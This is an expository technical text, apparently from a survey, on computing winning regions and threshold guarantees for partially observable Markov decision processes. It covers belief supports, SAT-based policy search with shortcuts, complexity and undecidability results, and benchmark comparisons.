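The union of two winning supports can be losing, as the two doors illustrate. L and R denote the states with the hazard on the left and on the right, omitting the latest signal for brevity. The support {L} is winning because the agent can open the right-hand door, and {R} is winning because it can open the left-hand one. From {L, R}, each of these policies has a positive probability of opening the wrong door.

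Listening with 85% reliability does not help, because the update always leaves the support {L, R} unchanged. The rare conclusive signals make {L, R} winning, because each reduces the support to {L} or {R}.

The union of two supports is winning if a single policy wins from both without knowing which one the agent started with. Junges and colleagues also prove that winning policies for two supports can always be combined into one that wins from both, but the combined policy may look up its current support. It can therefore open the right door from {L} and the left door from {R}. An agent that starts with {L, R} does not know which case it is in and must act the same way in both, so the union of two winning supports is not always winning.

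Because a policy can look up its support, we can speak of a set of winning supports without naming a policy for each. Such a set is called a winning region, and the maximal winning region contains all winning supports.

### The cheese maze

Junges and colleagues illustrate the role of memory with a small maze, a standard test problem in which a robot looks for cheese. It has 11 cells, arranged as a corridor with three arms leading south:

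| West end | | Junction | | East end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | | 7 | | 8 |
| 9 | | 10 | | 11 |

REACH contains cell 10, and AVOID contains cells 9 and 11. Every move succeeds, but the robot observes only which directions have a neighbouring cell. Cells 6, 7 and 8 therefore look alike to it, as do cells 2 and 4. It can recognise the junction and each of the two corners.

Suppose the robot starts in cell 6 or cell 8, so its support is {6, 8}. No memoryless policy wins from this support, because such a policy must treat cells 6, 7 and 8 the same way, as they give the same observation. If the robot goes south on this observation with any positive probability, it may enter cell 9 or 11. If it always goes north, it also goes north in cell 7 and never reaches the cheese.

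One bit of memory is enough. The controller first goes north and sets the bit when it reaches a corner. It then follows the corridor to the junction and turns south. When it again receives the observation shared by cells 6, 7 and 8, it continues south, because the robot can now only be in cell 7.

The supports provide this memory automatically. Going north from {6, 8} leads to {1} or {5}, since the corners look different. From {1}, the robot passes through {2}, {3} and {7} to {10}. From {5}, it takes the same route with {4} in place of {2}. Both routes reach the cheese five moves from {6, 8}.

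The maze is small enough to list every support. There are 20, out of 2,047 non-empty sets of cells, because the cells in a support must share an observation. The six that contain cell 9 or 11 are losing. The other 14 are winning, including {6, 7, 8}, from which the robot can also begin by going north.

Randomisation can sometimes replace memory. For example, a single memoryless policy that has to win from both corners should go east in cell 2 and west in cell 4, but these cells look alike. In both cells it can choose east or west by a coin toss. Elsewhere, it can go inwards from the corners and south from the junction and cell 7.

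From corner 1, the robot's first move takes it to cell 2. The coin then sends it either on to the junction or back to the corner, with probability 0.5 each. Every two moves it has another chance, so

Pr(junction not reached within 2n moves) = 2⁻ⁿ

The probability that the robot has not yet reached the junction is about one in a thousand after 20 moves and one in a million after 40. The robot needs four moves on average to reach the junction, compared with two if it remembers which corner it came from. The only run that fails goes back and forth between cells 1 and 2 for ever. Its probability is zero, and even that run never enters cell 9 or 11.

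The coin need not be fair. If it comes up east with probability 0.9, a robot from corner 1 usually reaches the junction at the first attempt. A robot from corner 5 then needs 20 moves on average, but it still arrives almost surely. If the coin always came up east, a robot from corner 5 would never arrive.

### What the search costs

Deciding whether a winning policy exists is EXPTIME-complete. An algorithm can decide it in time exponential in a polynomial of the input size, and it is at least as hard as every other problem with such an algorithm. Some of those problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this one has none either. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether P and NP differ, whereas NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time algorithms only if they do.

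| Task | State visible | State hidden | Memory needed when hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with positive probability | Path search in a graph | Path search in a graph | None, if the policy may randomise |
| Win almost surely | Polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete | Exponential in the worst case |
| Win almost surely without memory | Polynomial time | NP-complete | None |

Reaching the goal with positive probability is easy even when the state is hidden. If any path leads there, an agent that picks all its actions at random follows that path with positive probability. Reaching the goal almost surely is harder because the agent must choose actions that are right for every state in the support at once.

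*On Decision Problems for Probabilistic Büchi Automata* (Baier, Bertrand and Größer), a paper on machines that read infinite sequences of symbols, introduced the decision algorithm. It decides whether some policy can almost surely reach a set of states, either once or infinitely often. Several related questions are undecidable. The exponential running time comes from the number of supports, since n states that share an observation form 2ⁿ − 1 of them. After the supports are built, the graph analysis takes time polynomial in their number.

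In Junges and colleagues' experiments, one problem, in which a robot had to get past obstacles, had only 65 states but about 2.9 × 10¹⁷ supports, because the robot could distinguish just four observations. Another, in which a robot had to evade a pursuer, had 8,108 states but far fewer supports, about 4.4 × 10¹¹, because the robot could distinguish 4,172 observations. Better sensors can therefore make a larger model easier to analyse.

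No algorithm can avoid exponential time in general, as Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2009. Their proof starts from an alternating Turing machine, a theoretical computer that makes two kinds of choice. For one kind, at least one option must lead to acceptance, and for the other, every option must. Deciding whether such a machine accepts its input using a polynomial amount of storage is EXPTIME-complete.

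An earlier construction had turned this problem into a game between an agent with partial information and an opponent. Chatterjee and colleagues replaced the opponent with chance, which picks each possible next state with equal probability. They first gave the machine a step counter, so that it always halts within an exponential number of steps. If the opponent could defeat a deterministic policy, chance makes the same choices with probability at least

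(1/|S|) raised to the power 2^|S|

For ten states this bound is 10⁻¹⁰²⁴, which is still above zero, so the policy is not winning. An algorithm for almost-sure policies can therefore also solve the original problem about the machine.

A second construction from the same paper shows that even writing down a winning policy can take exponential space. A hidden random choice places the agent in one of several loops, whose lengths are different prime numbers. The agent sees nothing and has two actions. "Tick" moves it one state along its loop, and "#" leads to the goal from the last state of a loop but to permanent failure from any other state.

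With loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the agent has to tick 30 times, counting the tick that enters the loop, before it can be certain that it is in the last state of its loop. With the first ten primes, the POMDP has 132 states and the agent has to tick 6,469,693,230 times. A controller with fewer memory states than that would repeat a memory state before finishing the count. Since it must eventually play "#", it would also play it too early with positive probability. Randomising does not help, because any chance of playing "#" too early is a chance of failure.

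The number of supports is less of an obstacle when the policy runs, because the agent stores only the current one. A counter with 6.5 billion values fits into 33 bits, and an agent can store any support with one bit per state. Updating the support takes polynomial time per step. However, the table that lists an action for each support grows exponentially with the number of states, as does the work of filling it in.

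Limiting a controller's memory in advance makes the search easier. Chatterjee and colleagues proved in 2015 that finding a memoryless winning policy is NP-complete. Since exact probabilities do not matter, such a policy is a list of permitted actions for each observation. An algorithm can guess this list and check in polynomial time that every reachable state has a path to the goal. The result also holds for controllers whose number of memory states is fixed or polynomial in the size of the POMDP. A controller of exponential size would be too long to guess and check in polynomial time.

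In practice, small controllers are often enough. Chatterjee and colleagues found winning controllers with two memory states for robots crossing a hallway with traps, in models of up to 39,273 states. Robots that had to escape a randomly moving pursuer needed five, and the solver proved that four were too few. These controllers choose the action from the memory state alone, so a controller that also used the current observation might need fewer memory states.

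A designer can also reduce the memory by adding a sensor. *Sensor Synthesis for POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Topcu, 2017) gives the example of an agent that starts at the left end of three cells and has to grab a treasure at the right end. The agent fails if it grabs anywhere else or hits a wall. If all three cells look alike, the same kind of controller needs three memory states, one for each action in the sequence right, right, grab. If a sensor recognises the last cell, two memory states are enough. For a fixed number of extra observations and memory states, choosing the sensors and the policy together is still NP-complete.

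## Computing the winning region

A designer who needs one controller for one starting point can stop searching after finding one winning policy. A robot that may start in many places, or that learns while it acts, needs a way to check whether it can still win from each support. The maximal winning region is the set of all winning supports. Once a program has computed it, checking whether the robot can win from a belief takes a single look-up of the belief's support.

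Two properties determine whether an agent can act on a set W of supports that contain no AVOID states. As before, W permits an action in a support B if every support the action can lead to is also in W.

- W is deadlock-free if it permits at least one action in each of its supports.
- W is productive if, for every support B in W and every state s in B, some path of permitted actions leads from s to REACH.

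For the corridor robot, the set with the supports {lobby} and {east} is deadlock-free, because the robot can drive back and forth between the two places. It isn't productive, because the robot would have to leave the set to reach the charger. Adding {charger} makes it productive.

Junges and colleagues define "productive" using only paths of supports. The earlier example with the look-alike states 1 and 2 shows that this condition is too weak, so the definition above also tracks the true state.

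An agent can use any productive set W, even a small one. As shown earlier, it wins almost surely from every support in W if it chooses at random among the permitted actions, regardless of the supports outside W. If the specification only requires avoidance, a deadlock-free set is enough.

A region containing only {lobby}, {east} and {charger} gives the robot no guidance if it starts in {east, west}, although that support is also winning. A larger region covers more starting points and permits more actions. Adding supports never removes a permitted action, so the union of two productive sets is also productive. There is therefore a largest productive set, which is the maximal winning region.

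### Deleting the losing supports

The direct method starts with too many supports and deletes the losing ones:

1. Let W be the set of all supports that contain no AVOID state.
2. In each support in W, permit exactly the actions that lead only to supports in W.
3. Delete every support that contains a state from which no path of permitted actions leads to REACH.
4. If step 3 deleted anything, return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

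In the two-door problem, W initially contains {L, R}, {L}, {R} and the goal. Only listening is permitted from {L, R}, because opening a door might lead to the hazard. With ordinary signals, listening leaves the support at {L, R}, so no path leads to the goal and step 3 deletes {L, R}. The other three supports remain. If the rare conclusive signals are available, listening can lead to {L} or {R} and from there to the goal, so {L, R} stays.

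One deletion can trigger another. Suppose the agent starts in a lift that takes it at random either straight to the goal or to the two doors, with ordinary signals. The first round keeps the lift because it has a path to the goal, but deletes {L, R}. Riding the lift could now lead out of W, so the second round deletes the lift too.

The method never deletes a winning support, because while W contains all winning supports, it permits every action of a winning policy, and these actions give each state a path to the goal. When the deletions end, W is productive, so every remaining support is winning. W is then exactly the maximal winning region. Before that point, W may still contain losing supports, as it did with the lift, so stopping the computation early does not give a usable result.

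If a specification only requires avoidance, step 3 simplifies to deleting supports with no permitted action. A run may still take many steps to become unsafe. Belly and colleagues prove that if no policy stays safe almost surely in a POMDP with n states, then under every policy some run becomes unsafe within 2ⁿ − 1 steps.

Each round takes time polynomial in the number of supports, but that number can be very large. Junges and colleagues tested a model of a rover managing its fuel that has only 270 states but 5.6 × 10¹⁴ supports. Storing one bit for each support would take 70 terabytes, and a program that handled a billion supports per second would need six and a half days for a single pass. Another of their models, in which a robot collects rocks, has 816 states and 7.7 × 10²⁵ supports, so a single pass at the same speed would take 2.4 billion years.

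Some models have fewer cases to track. *A PSPACE Algorithm for Almost-Sure Rabin Objectives in Multi-Environment MDPs* (2024) adapts the deletion method to an agent that sees its state but doesn't know which of several environments it is in. The environment never changes, so the agent can only rule out candidate environments. Polynomial memory is enough to solve this problem.

For general POMDPs, a program can try to avoid listing the supports by storing sets of them as decision diagrams, which are graphs that represent large sets of bit strings compactly when the sets are regular. Junges and colleagues also implemented this, using the probabilistic model checker Storm and describing the belief-support MDP with one bit per POMDP state. Storm finished on only three of their twelve test problems.

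### Searching for a small policy

The alternative is to search for policies instead of classifying supports. A SAT solver is a program that receives a formula over true-or-false variables and either finds values that make it true or proves that there are none. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2015 how to write "this POMDP has a memoryless winning policy" as such a formula. In the version that Junges and colleagues use, it has three groups of variables:

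- A(z, a) is true if the policy takes action a with positive probability on observation z.
- C(s) is true if the agent may reach state s.
- P(s, j) is true if the policy allows a path of at most j steps from s to REACH.

The smallest j for which P(s, j) is true is the rank of s. The formula combines these constraints:

- **Start.** C(s) is true for every state s in the starting support.
- **Choice.** For every observation z, A(z, a) is true for at least one action a.
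- **Closure.** If C(s) and A(obs(s), a) are true, then C(s′) is true for every state s′ that action a can lead to from s.
- **Avoidance.** C(s) is false for every state in AVOID.
- **Progress.** If C(s) is true, then P(s, k) is true, where k is a limit on the length of paths that the designer chooses.

Further constraints define P. States in REACH have rank 0. For any other state s, P(s, 0) is false, and P(s, j) is true exactly when some action of the policy can lead from s to a state s′ for which P(s′, j − 1) is true.

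The actions depend on z and not on s, so the policy treats look-alike states the same way. The formula has no variables for supports. As the number of states grows, the number of variables grows at most quadratically, and the number of clauses, the small conditions that make up the formula, grows at most cubically.

For the corridor robot starting in the lobby, the solver can choose "enter the east corridor" in the lobby and "turn left" in a corridor. C is then true for the lobby, the east corridor and the charger, whose ranks are 2, 1 and 0, so k = 2 is enough. If the robot starts in {east, west} instead, turning left would make C true for the stairs, which the avoidance constraint rules out. The robot must then drive back whenever it is in a corridor, so no path leads to the charger and the formula has no solution.

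If the formula has a solution, whatever the value of k, the policy it encodes wins. The lack of a solution rules out a winning memoryless policy only when k is at least the number of states. Since the formula grows with k, Chatterjee and colleagues suggest trying small values first. To search for a policy with m memory states, one builds the memory into the model, which makes the model m times larger.

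The SAT-based search was compared with the best existing program that builds the belief-support MDP explicitly, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. On the smallest of nine hallway models, with 3,573 states, the explicit program took 129 seconds and the SAT-based search took 0.6. The explicit program timed out on the other eight. The SAT-based search solved all but the largest, taking 1,157 seconds for 39,273 states. The gap was smaller on other problems. On a rock-sampling model with 25,173 states, the explicit program took 197 seconds and the SAT-based search took 79.

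These times somewhat understate how long the SAT method takes because they exclude the time spent writing the formula, and because the researchers inspected each hallway model to choose a suitable k. A designer facing a new problem knows neither k nor the amount of memory required. The search also yields a policy for only one starting support, whereas the winning region has to cover many.

### Treating won supports as goals

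Junges and colleagues remove these restrictions by running the search repeatedly. Whenever the solver finds a winning policy, they add a "shortcut" to the model, an extra action that means "follow that policy from here on". The shortcut leads straight to REACH from states where the stored policy wins, and to AVOID from all others. Adding it doesn't change which supports are winning, but it lets a memoryless policy win from more of them, because the policy only has to reach a support already known to be winning.

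The basic algorithm is as follows:

1. Store the REACH states, grouped by observation, as the first won supports.
2. Let the solver look for a policy, with or without shortcuts, that wins from a support not contained in any stored one.
3. If it finds one, store the set of states with C(s) true for each observation, and return to step 2.
4. If it finds none, stop.

The corridor robot needs two successful searches. The first finds the policy for the lobby and adds {lobby} and {east}. The second finds a policy in which the robot drives back from {east, west} to the lobby and takes the shortcut there. This adds {east, west} and therefore {west}, since every non-empty subset of a winning support is winning. The three stored supports, {charger}, {lobby} and {east, west}, now cover all five supports in the maximal region. The robot now has the bit of memory it needed, although each search was for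 a memoryless policy.

Step 3 can merge all reached states that share an observation into one support because the same policy wins from all of them. Supports won by different policies, such as {L} and {R} in the two-door problem, must stay separate. For each observation, the solver must therefore pick one stored support that contains every state in which the agent might take the shortcut.

A faster version of the algorithm leaves the model unchanged and expresses the shortcuts as additional constraints, including an option to take one action before the shortcut. It also replaces the variables P(s, j) with one real number per state and requires that some permitted action can lead to a state with a smaller number. The formula then no longer grows with k, and nobody has to choose k. Handling the numbers requires an SMT solver, which extends a SAT solver with arithmetic.

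Between searches, the program uses simple graph computations to settle easy cases. For example, if a state is losing even for an agent that sees everything, the program marks it as lost without calling the solver. The program also keeps most of the formula from one search to the next, and it tries to extend each new policy to more states before storing it.

### Why the method can stop too early

The method is sound, meaning that every support it stores is winning. Junges and colleagues prove that the region is productive after every iteration, so a designer can stop whenever the region is large enough, which the deletion method does not allow. However, a search that grows the region from below can end before it has found every winning support.

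Suppose a robot knows that it starts in the first of two rooms that look alike. Pulling the left lever there opens the exit with probability one half and otherwise moves the robot to the second room. In the second room, the right lever opens the exit with probability one half and otherwise moves the robot back to the first. The wrong lever in either room drops the robot through a trapdoor. The robot wins almost surely by alternating between the left and right levers, starting with the left.

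The SAT-based method doesn't find this policy. A memoryless policy has to treat both rooms the same way, so it eventually pulls a wrong lever. A shortcut doesn't help, because after the left lever the robot may be in the second room, which the program hasn't yet added to its winning region and can't add until it has added the first room. The search stops with only the exit in its region. The deletion method keeps both rooms, because each has a permitted lever and a path to the exit.

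Here one bit of memory built into the model solves the problem. In general, the SAT-based method becomes complete if the designer keeps adding memory, but each addition enlarges the model, and exponentially many memory states may be needed.

Even when the method finds a policy, it may need very many searches. In the earlier example with hidden loops of length 2, 3 and 5, the agent has to tick 30 times before it can act. Each search can extend a won support by only one tick, so winning from the start takes at least 30 searches. If the loop lengths were the first ten primes, it would need more than six billion. The method avoids listing supports only when simple policies cover most of the region.

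### Results on twelve grid problems

Junges and colleagues tested the method on six kinds of grid world, with two instances of each. In Rocks, a robot has to bring a valuable rock to a drop-off zone without picking up a dangerous one. In Refuel, a rover has to cross the grid with a limited battery and noisy readings of its position and charge. In Evade, a robot has to get past a faster agent. In Intercept, it has to catch an agent before the agent escapes, and in Avoid, it has to keep its distance from patrols. In Obstacle, a robot with uncertain movements has to find the exit and observes only whether it is at a trap or the exit.

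All runs used one core of a laptop, with limits of 6 GB of memory and 15 minutes. The first number after each name in the table is the side length of the grid. The second is the battery capacity in Refuel, and the range of vision in Evade, Avoid and Intercept. Times are in seconds. "Whole region" means the iteration ran until it found nothing new, and "start only" means it stopped once it had a policy for the starting support.

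| Problem | States | Supports | Shortcuts, whole region | Shortcuts, start only | One-shot search, best settings | Model checking of supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks 4 | 331 | 3.5 × 10⁵ | 19 | 17 | 120 | 400 |
| Rocks 6 | 816 | 7.7 × 10²⁵ | 753 | 226 | Timeout | Timeout |
| Refuel 6, 8 | 270 | 5.6 × 10¹⁴ | 6 | 2 | 2 | 219 |
| Refuel 7, 7 | 302 | 7.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3 | 2 | <1 | Out of memory |
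| Evade 6, 2 | 4,232 | 1.1 × 10⁸ | 142 | 49 | 12 | Timeout |
| Evade 7, 2 | 8,108 | 4.4 × 10¹¹ | 613 | 576 | 270 | Timeout |
| Avoid 6, 3 | 5,976 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 167 | 10 | 22 | Timeout |
| Avoid 7, 4 | 13,021 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 745 | 40 | 53 | Timeout |
| Intercept 7, 1 | 4,705 | 6.4 × 10¹⁰ | 116 | 11 | 8 | Timeout |
| Intercept 7, 2 | 4,705 | 2.7 × 10⁹ | 86 | 2 | 1 | Timeout |
| Obstacle 6 | 37 | 1.1 × 10⁹ | 2 | <1 | 1 | 6 |
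| Obstacle 8 | 65 | 2.9 × 10¹⁷ | 30 | <1 | 195 | Out of memory |

The shortcut method finished on all twelve problems, and its running time was little related to the number of supports. Refuel 7, 7 has about 670 billion times as many supports as Evade 6, 2, yet it took 3 seconds while Evade 6, 2 took 142. Evade 6, 2 has 14 times as many states, which makes each formula larger. Running time also depends on the number of calls to the solver, which was highest for Rocks 6, at 13,650.

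The program can handle 10²⁵ supports because it stores only the largest ones. In Rocks 6, it found about 7.7 × 10²⁵ winning supports, nearly all the supports there are. This is almost exactly 2⁸⁶, the number of subsets of 86 look-alike states, which suggests that a single stored support represents nearly the whole region. In Refuel 6, 8, by contrast, the program found about 1.2 × 10¹¹ winning supports, roughly one in 4,700 of the total.

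Whether shortcuts beat the one-shot search depends on what the designer is assumed to know. The column with the best settings shows how long the search took after the researchers had found, by hand, the smallest memory and path limit that worked for each problem, and it excludes the time spent on that tuning. Even so, shortcuts were faster on six problems and slower on five. With fixed settings of two memory states and k = 30, the one-shot search solved only four of the twelve problems. It timed out on six, and in both Obstacle problems no policy exists within those limits. Too much memory can also slow the search. On Evade 6, 2, it took 12 seconds without memory and timed out at the fixed settings.

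Running the iteration to the end takes longer than stopping once it finds a policy for the starting point, but it can produce a much larger region. In Refuel 6, 8, the region grew from 8.4 million supports to about 120 billion with four more seconds of computation. In Avoid 7, 4, it grew by a factor of about four million, and the time rose from 40 to 745 seconds.

Junges and colleagues report that the method's winning regions coincided with the maximal ones on their problems. But the model checker finished on only three of the twelve problems, so there is little evidence that this holds for the larger ones. The problems are also all small grid worlds, and the researchers wrote their own version of the one-shot search for the comparison.

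### Newer methods

Research in 2025 and 2026 has mostly changed the question instead of computing the same region faster. The original problem remains EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can be fast on every model. One way to handle larger models is to split them into parts. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) does this for environments a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle.

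SAT solvers can also be used for other guarantees. *Constrained and Robust Policy Synthesis with Satisfiability-Modulo-Probabilistic-Model-Checking* (2025) combines one with a probabilistic model checker so that the search can account for exact probabilities. It looks for individual policies that satisfy constraints, not for winning regions. Asadi and colleagues show that SAT-style search could in principle also find limit-sure policies, since finding one with a fixed amount of memory is NP-complete, like the almost-sure problem. The search is more complicated, however, because the permitted actions alone no longer determine whether a policy works. It must also specify which actions are much rarer than others, as with the agent that waits many times for each time it commits.

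Computing the winning region faster does not help when the maximal region is too small. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, study agents that perceive through a neural network. They find that a method that tracks only which states are possible, and not how likely each perception error is, is sound but can be too cautious to be usable.

Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026), in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog*, use winning supports even when the agent's own support isn't winning. If the agent's support contains a smaller, winning support, the agent can follow the policy for that smaller support and succeed with at least the probability that its belief assigns to it. In the two-door problem, {L} is winning, so an agent that is 97% sure the hazard is on the left can open the right-hand door and succeed with probability at least 0.97.

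To find such supports for any LTL task, they first compute the states in which an agent that sees everything could remain forever while fulfilling the task. They then build only the part of the belief-support MDP that overlaps with those states, and check pairs of support and true state in that part. A planner that samples possible futures steers the agent towards the certified supports. In principle this pruning loses nothing, because an agent that can win from some other support will almost surely reach a certified one.

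In a small example, the method certified a success probability of 0.8. Bouton and colleagues' earlier approach, which assigns rewards as if the agent could see the state, gave a probability of 1 for the same task, but its policy never succeeded.

Zhou and colleagues handle enlarged models with up to 43,200 states, for which certification took about 190 seconds. These figures are not directly comparable with the results for shortcuts. Their rock-sampling problem is based on the one from Junges and colleagues, but the models and tasks differ, and Zhou and colleagues didn't run the SAT-based method on their own models.

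When the task is to reach a recognisable goal once, the certified region covers only what happens after arrival, because only then can the agent remain in place for ever while fulfilling the task. The planner has to find the way to the goal by sampling. On a 50 by 50 grid with traps, it reached the goal safely with a reported probability of 0.334. On the harder task of returning to the goal again and again without touching a trap, the reported probability was 0.530. Every run that fulfils the second task also fulfils the first, so a success rate of at least 0.530 was possible on the first task too, but the planner didn't achieve it. On the largest grid, its success rate on the first task was 0.000. A low success rate from this method therefore doesn't show that the starting support is losing, or even that the best policy does badly.

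## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Many tasks, such as the two doors with ordinary signals, have no almost-sure controller. As another example, suppose a robot can reach its goal only along a narrow walkway, where each step carries a 1% risk of sliding off the edge. No policy wins almost surely, whether the walkway is three steps long or three hundred. But the robot crosses the short one with probability 0.99³ ≈ 0.97 and the long one with probability 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. A threshold specification can distinguish these cases because it requires only that the probability of reaching REACH without entering AVOID be above some λ.

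The simplifications behind the winning region no longer apply, because the probability of success depends on the whole belief, not just its support, and on the transition probabilities, not just the transition graph. For example, a robot may need three successful moves in a row. If each move works 90% of the time, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, but if each works 88% of the time, the probability is only 0.88³ ≈ 0.681. Both models have the same transition graph, but only the first satisfies a guarantee of "more than 0.7".

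### Why no algorithm can decide every case

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved that no algorithm can decide, for every model and threshold, whether some policy succeeds with probability above the threshold. Their result covers both reaching and avoiding states, and extends to approximate versions of the problem.

The difficulty already arises for an agent that sees nothing. Its policy is a list of actions fixed in advance, and the environment has finitely many states and moves between them at random after each action. Such an environment is a probabilistic finite automaton, and the question is whether it accepts some list with probability above λ. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (Rote, 2024) presents two proofs that no algorithm can answer this question in general. The more intuitive proof comes from Anne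 Condon and Richard Lipton.

The proof uses a machine with a finite program and two counters, which it can raise, lower and test for zero. Such machines can carry out any computation, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine of this kind halts. The proof constructs an environment in which the agent's actions spell out a record of a halting run. The agent writes a counter value of n as n copies of a symbol. The environment is meant to let the agent reach the goal only if the record is correct.

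Finite memory is enough to check that each step follows the program, but not that a counter value carries over correctly to the next step, because the values can be arbitrarily large. The environment therefore tosses coins. To test whether i copies of "a" and j copies of "b" are equal in number, it tosses a red coin twice for each "a", an orange coin twice for each "b", and a blue and a green coin once each for every symbol of either kind. It needs to remember only which coins have come up heads every time.

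If i = j, each coin gets 2i tosses, so an all-heads streak is as likely for red or orange as for blue or green. If i = 10 and j = 22, the red coin gets 20 tosses, while blue and green get 32 each. Red then has about a one-in-a-million chance of an all-heads streak, compared with about one in two billion that either blue or green has one. A streak for red or orange alone is therefore evidence that i and j differ, and a streak for blue or green alone is evidence that they are equal. If i and j differ by a multiple of 12, evidence of a difference is at least 2,048 times as likely as evidence of equality. The environment detects all other differences by counting modulo 12.

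Almost every test is inconclusive, so the agent has to repeat the whole record many times. A repetition passes if all its tests indicate a match and fails if all of them indicate a difference. The environment sends the agent to the goal at the first pass and to permanent failure after ten fails. With a correct record, passes and fails are equally likely, so the probability of ten fails before the first pass is 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. With an incorrect record, the probability of a pass before the tenth fail is at most about 0.5%.

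The agent's best probability of success is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and below 0.01 if it does not. An algorithm that decided whether some policy succeeds with probability above one half would also decide whether the machine halts. So would an algorithm that estimated the best probability to within 0.4, which means approximation does not help either.

The environments in this proof are far from ordinary robot tasks. For a machine that halts after m steps, Rote estimates that the agent has to repeat the record roughly 5 · 4^(m²) times, which is about 8 × 10⁶⁰ for ten steps. The theorem rules out a method that works on every model, but one may still work on a designer's particular model. However, keeping the model small does not always make the question decidable. Rote also constructs a fixed automaton with 11 states and 53 input symbols for which no algorithm can answer the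 question for every starting distribution.

### How much memory a threshold requires

In the two-door problem, policies can get arbitrarily close to the best probability, 1, but none attains it. In other problems a policy does attain it, but only with unlimited memory. Suppose that at each step there is a 5% chance that the agent must open a door immediately, and otherwise it hears another signal. Opening a door voluntarily never helps, because further signals can only improve the choice. The best policy is to keep listening until forced to choose and then open the door that most signals favour. Chakraborty and colleagues use a similar rule for forcing a choice in a card-guessing game.

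This policy succeeds with probability 0.9526, but it has to track the exact lead, which can grow without limit. A controller that stops counting at a lead of one succeeds with probability 0.876. Stopping at two raises this to 0.940, and stopping at three to 0.951. Wherever the count stops, some sequences of signals make the controller choose the less likely door, so no finite controller attains the optimum.

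Yet for any threshold λ strictly below the optimum, some finite-state controller exceeds λ. The argument is short for reaching a goal. Suppose a policy σ reaches REACH safely with a probability above λ. The probability that it does so within d steps approaches this total as d grows, so it exceeds λ for some finite d. There are only finitely many histories of up to d steps, so a controller can store them all, copy σ for d steps and then do anything. The argument fails for "at least λ" if λ is the optimum, because the probability within d steps may never reach λ.

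Staying safe for ever needs another argument, because a run that is safe after d steps may still become unsafe later. Chakraborty and colleagues supply one for policies that avoid unsafe states with a probability above λ. Let W be the set of beliefs from which some policy stays safe almost surely. Their proof has three steps:

1. From any belief outside W, every policy has at least some fixed probability η > 0 of becoming unsafe within a fixed number of steps. The probability of staying both safe and outside W through k such periods is at most (1 − η)ᵏ, which tends to zero. So almost every run that stays safe for ever enters W.
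2. The policy σ therefore enters W with a probability above λ. By the argument for reaching a goal, it does so within some finite number d of steps, still with a probability above λ.
3. A controller can copy σ for up to d steps and switch to an almost-surely safe policy as soon as the belief enters W. That policy needs only finite memory, because it can track the belief support.

The paper's appendix bounds the period in step 1 by the number of states, but this bound is too small. Suppose an agent starts in the first state of one of three loops, of lengths 2, 3 and 5, without knowing which. Each of its three actions moves it one state along the loop, but is fatal in the last state of one loop, which is different for each action. With the unsafe state, this POMDP has 11 states. An agent that receives no observations can choose a safe action 29 times in a row, but its thirtieth action must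 carry a risk. The proof still works with a period of 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which Belly and colleagues established for n states.

A program that lists all finite-state controllers by size and checks each one will therefore eventually find a solution if one exists, but may run forever if none does. No algorithm can compute, from the POMDP and the threshold, how much memory is enough. If one could, checking all controllers up to that size would decide the problem.

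### What each method proves

No method can work on every model, so existing methods differ in what a successful search proves and what a failed search rules out. The program PAYNT searches through controllers, while Chakraborty and colleagues' method, CPLUS, learns a controller from a planner.

| Method | If it succeeds | If it finishes without success |
|---|---|---|
| Solving for unknown probabilities | A controller with k memory states meets the threshold | None with k memory states does, provided the solver is exact |
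| Search over controllers (PAYNT) | A deterministic controller of the chosen size meets it | No deterministic controller of that size does |
| Partial exploration of beliefs (Storm) | A policy meets it | No policy does, if an upper bound lies below the threshold |
| Game-based abstraction | A policy meets it even if an opponent resolves what the agent cannot see | Nothing |
| Bounded-horizon constraint solving | A policy meets its limits on every branch within h steps | No policy does so within h steps |
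| Learning from a planner (CPLUS) | The controller it returns meets the threshold | Nothing |

In their 2017 paper, Junges and colleagues fix the number of memory states and treat the probabilities of the controller's choices as unknowns in a Markov chain. Suppose the controller takes an action with probability p, the action leads to a given state with probability 0.6, and the controller then keeps its memory state with probability q. This transition has probability 0.6 · p · q. States that look alike share the same unknowns, so the controller cannot treat them differently. In the two-door example, with three actions and three possible observations before a door opens, one memory state gives 6 unknowns, two give 30 and three give 72.

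A solver then searches for values that raise the probability of success above λ. It can ignore controllers that give an available action zero probability, because if any controller with k memory states exceeds a strict threshold, so does one that takes every available action with positive probability. Ignoring them avoids sudden drops like the one at x = 0 in the corridor robot example. If every value in a region works, the designer also learns how far the controller's probabilities can shift without breaking the guarantee.

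Deterministic controllers are easier to search than randomised ones. In *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*, Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) note that finding the best deterministic controller of a fixed size is NP-complete. Finding the best randomised one is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Their method, which PAYNT implements, can rule out a whole family of controllers at once. It lets the controller see the true state, which turns the family into an ordinary MDP. If the best policy for this MDP fails to meet the threshold, so does every controller in the family.

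For the corridor robot, the best policy that observes the state turns left in the east corridor and drives back in the west one, and it succeeds with probability 1. No controller with one memory state can do this, because the corridors look alike. PAYNT would therefore split the family of such controllers into those that turn left in a corridor, which succeed with probability 0.5, and those that drive back, which never arrive. For a threshold of 0.9 it can discard both halves, which proves that one memory state is not enough, and then add memory for the observation "corridor", where the conflict arose. If part of a controller is enough to violate the specification, PAYNT also discards every other controller that contains that part.

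The model checker Storm explores the beliefs reachable from the initial belief, up to some limit. At each belief where it stops, it assumes that the agent switches to a simple fixed controller. The agent could do this, so the result is a lower bound on the best achievable probability. In the two-door example, suppose the fixed controller opens the favoured door. Exploring one signal then proves that some policy succeeds with probability 0.85. Exploring three signals raises this to 0.939, and five to 0.973.

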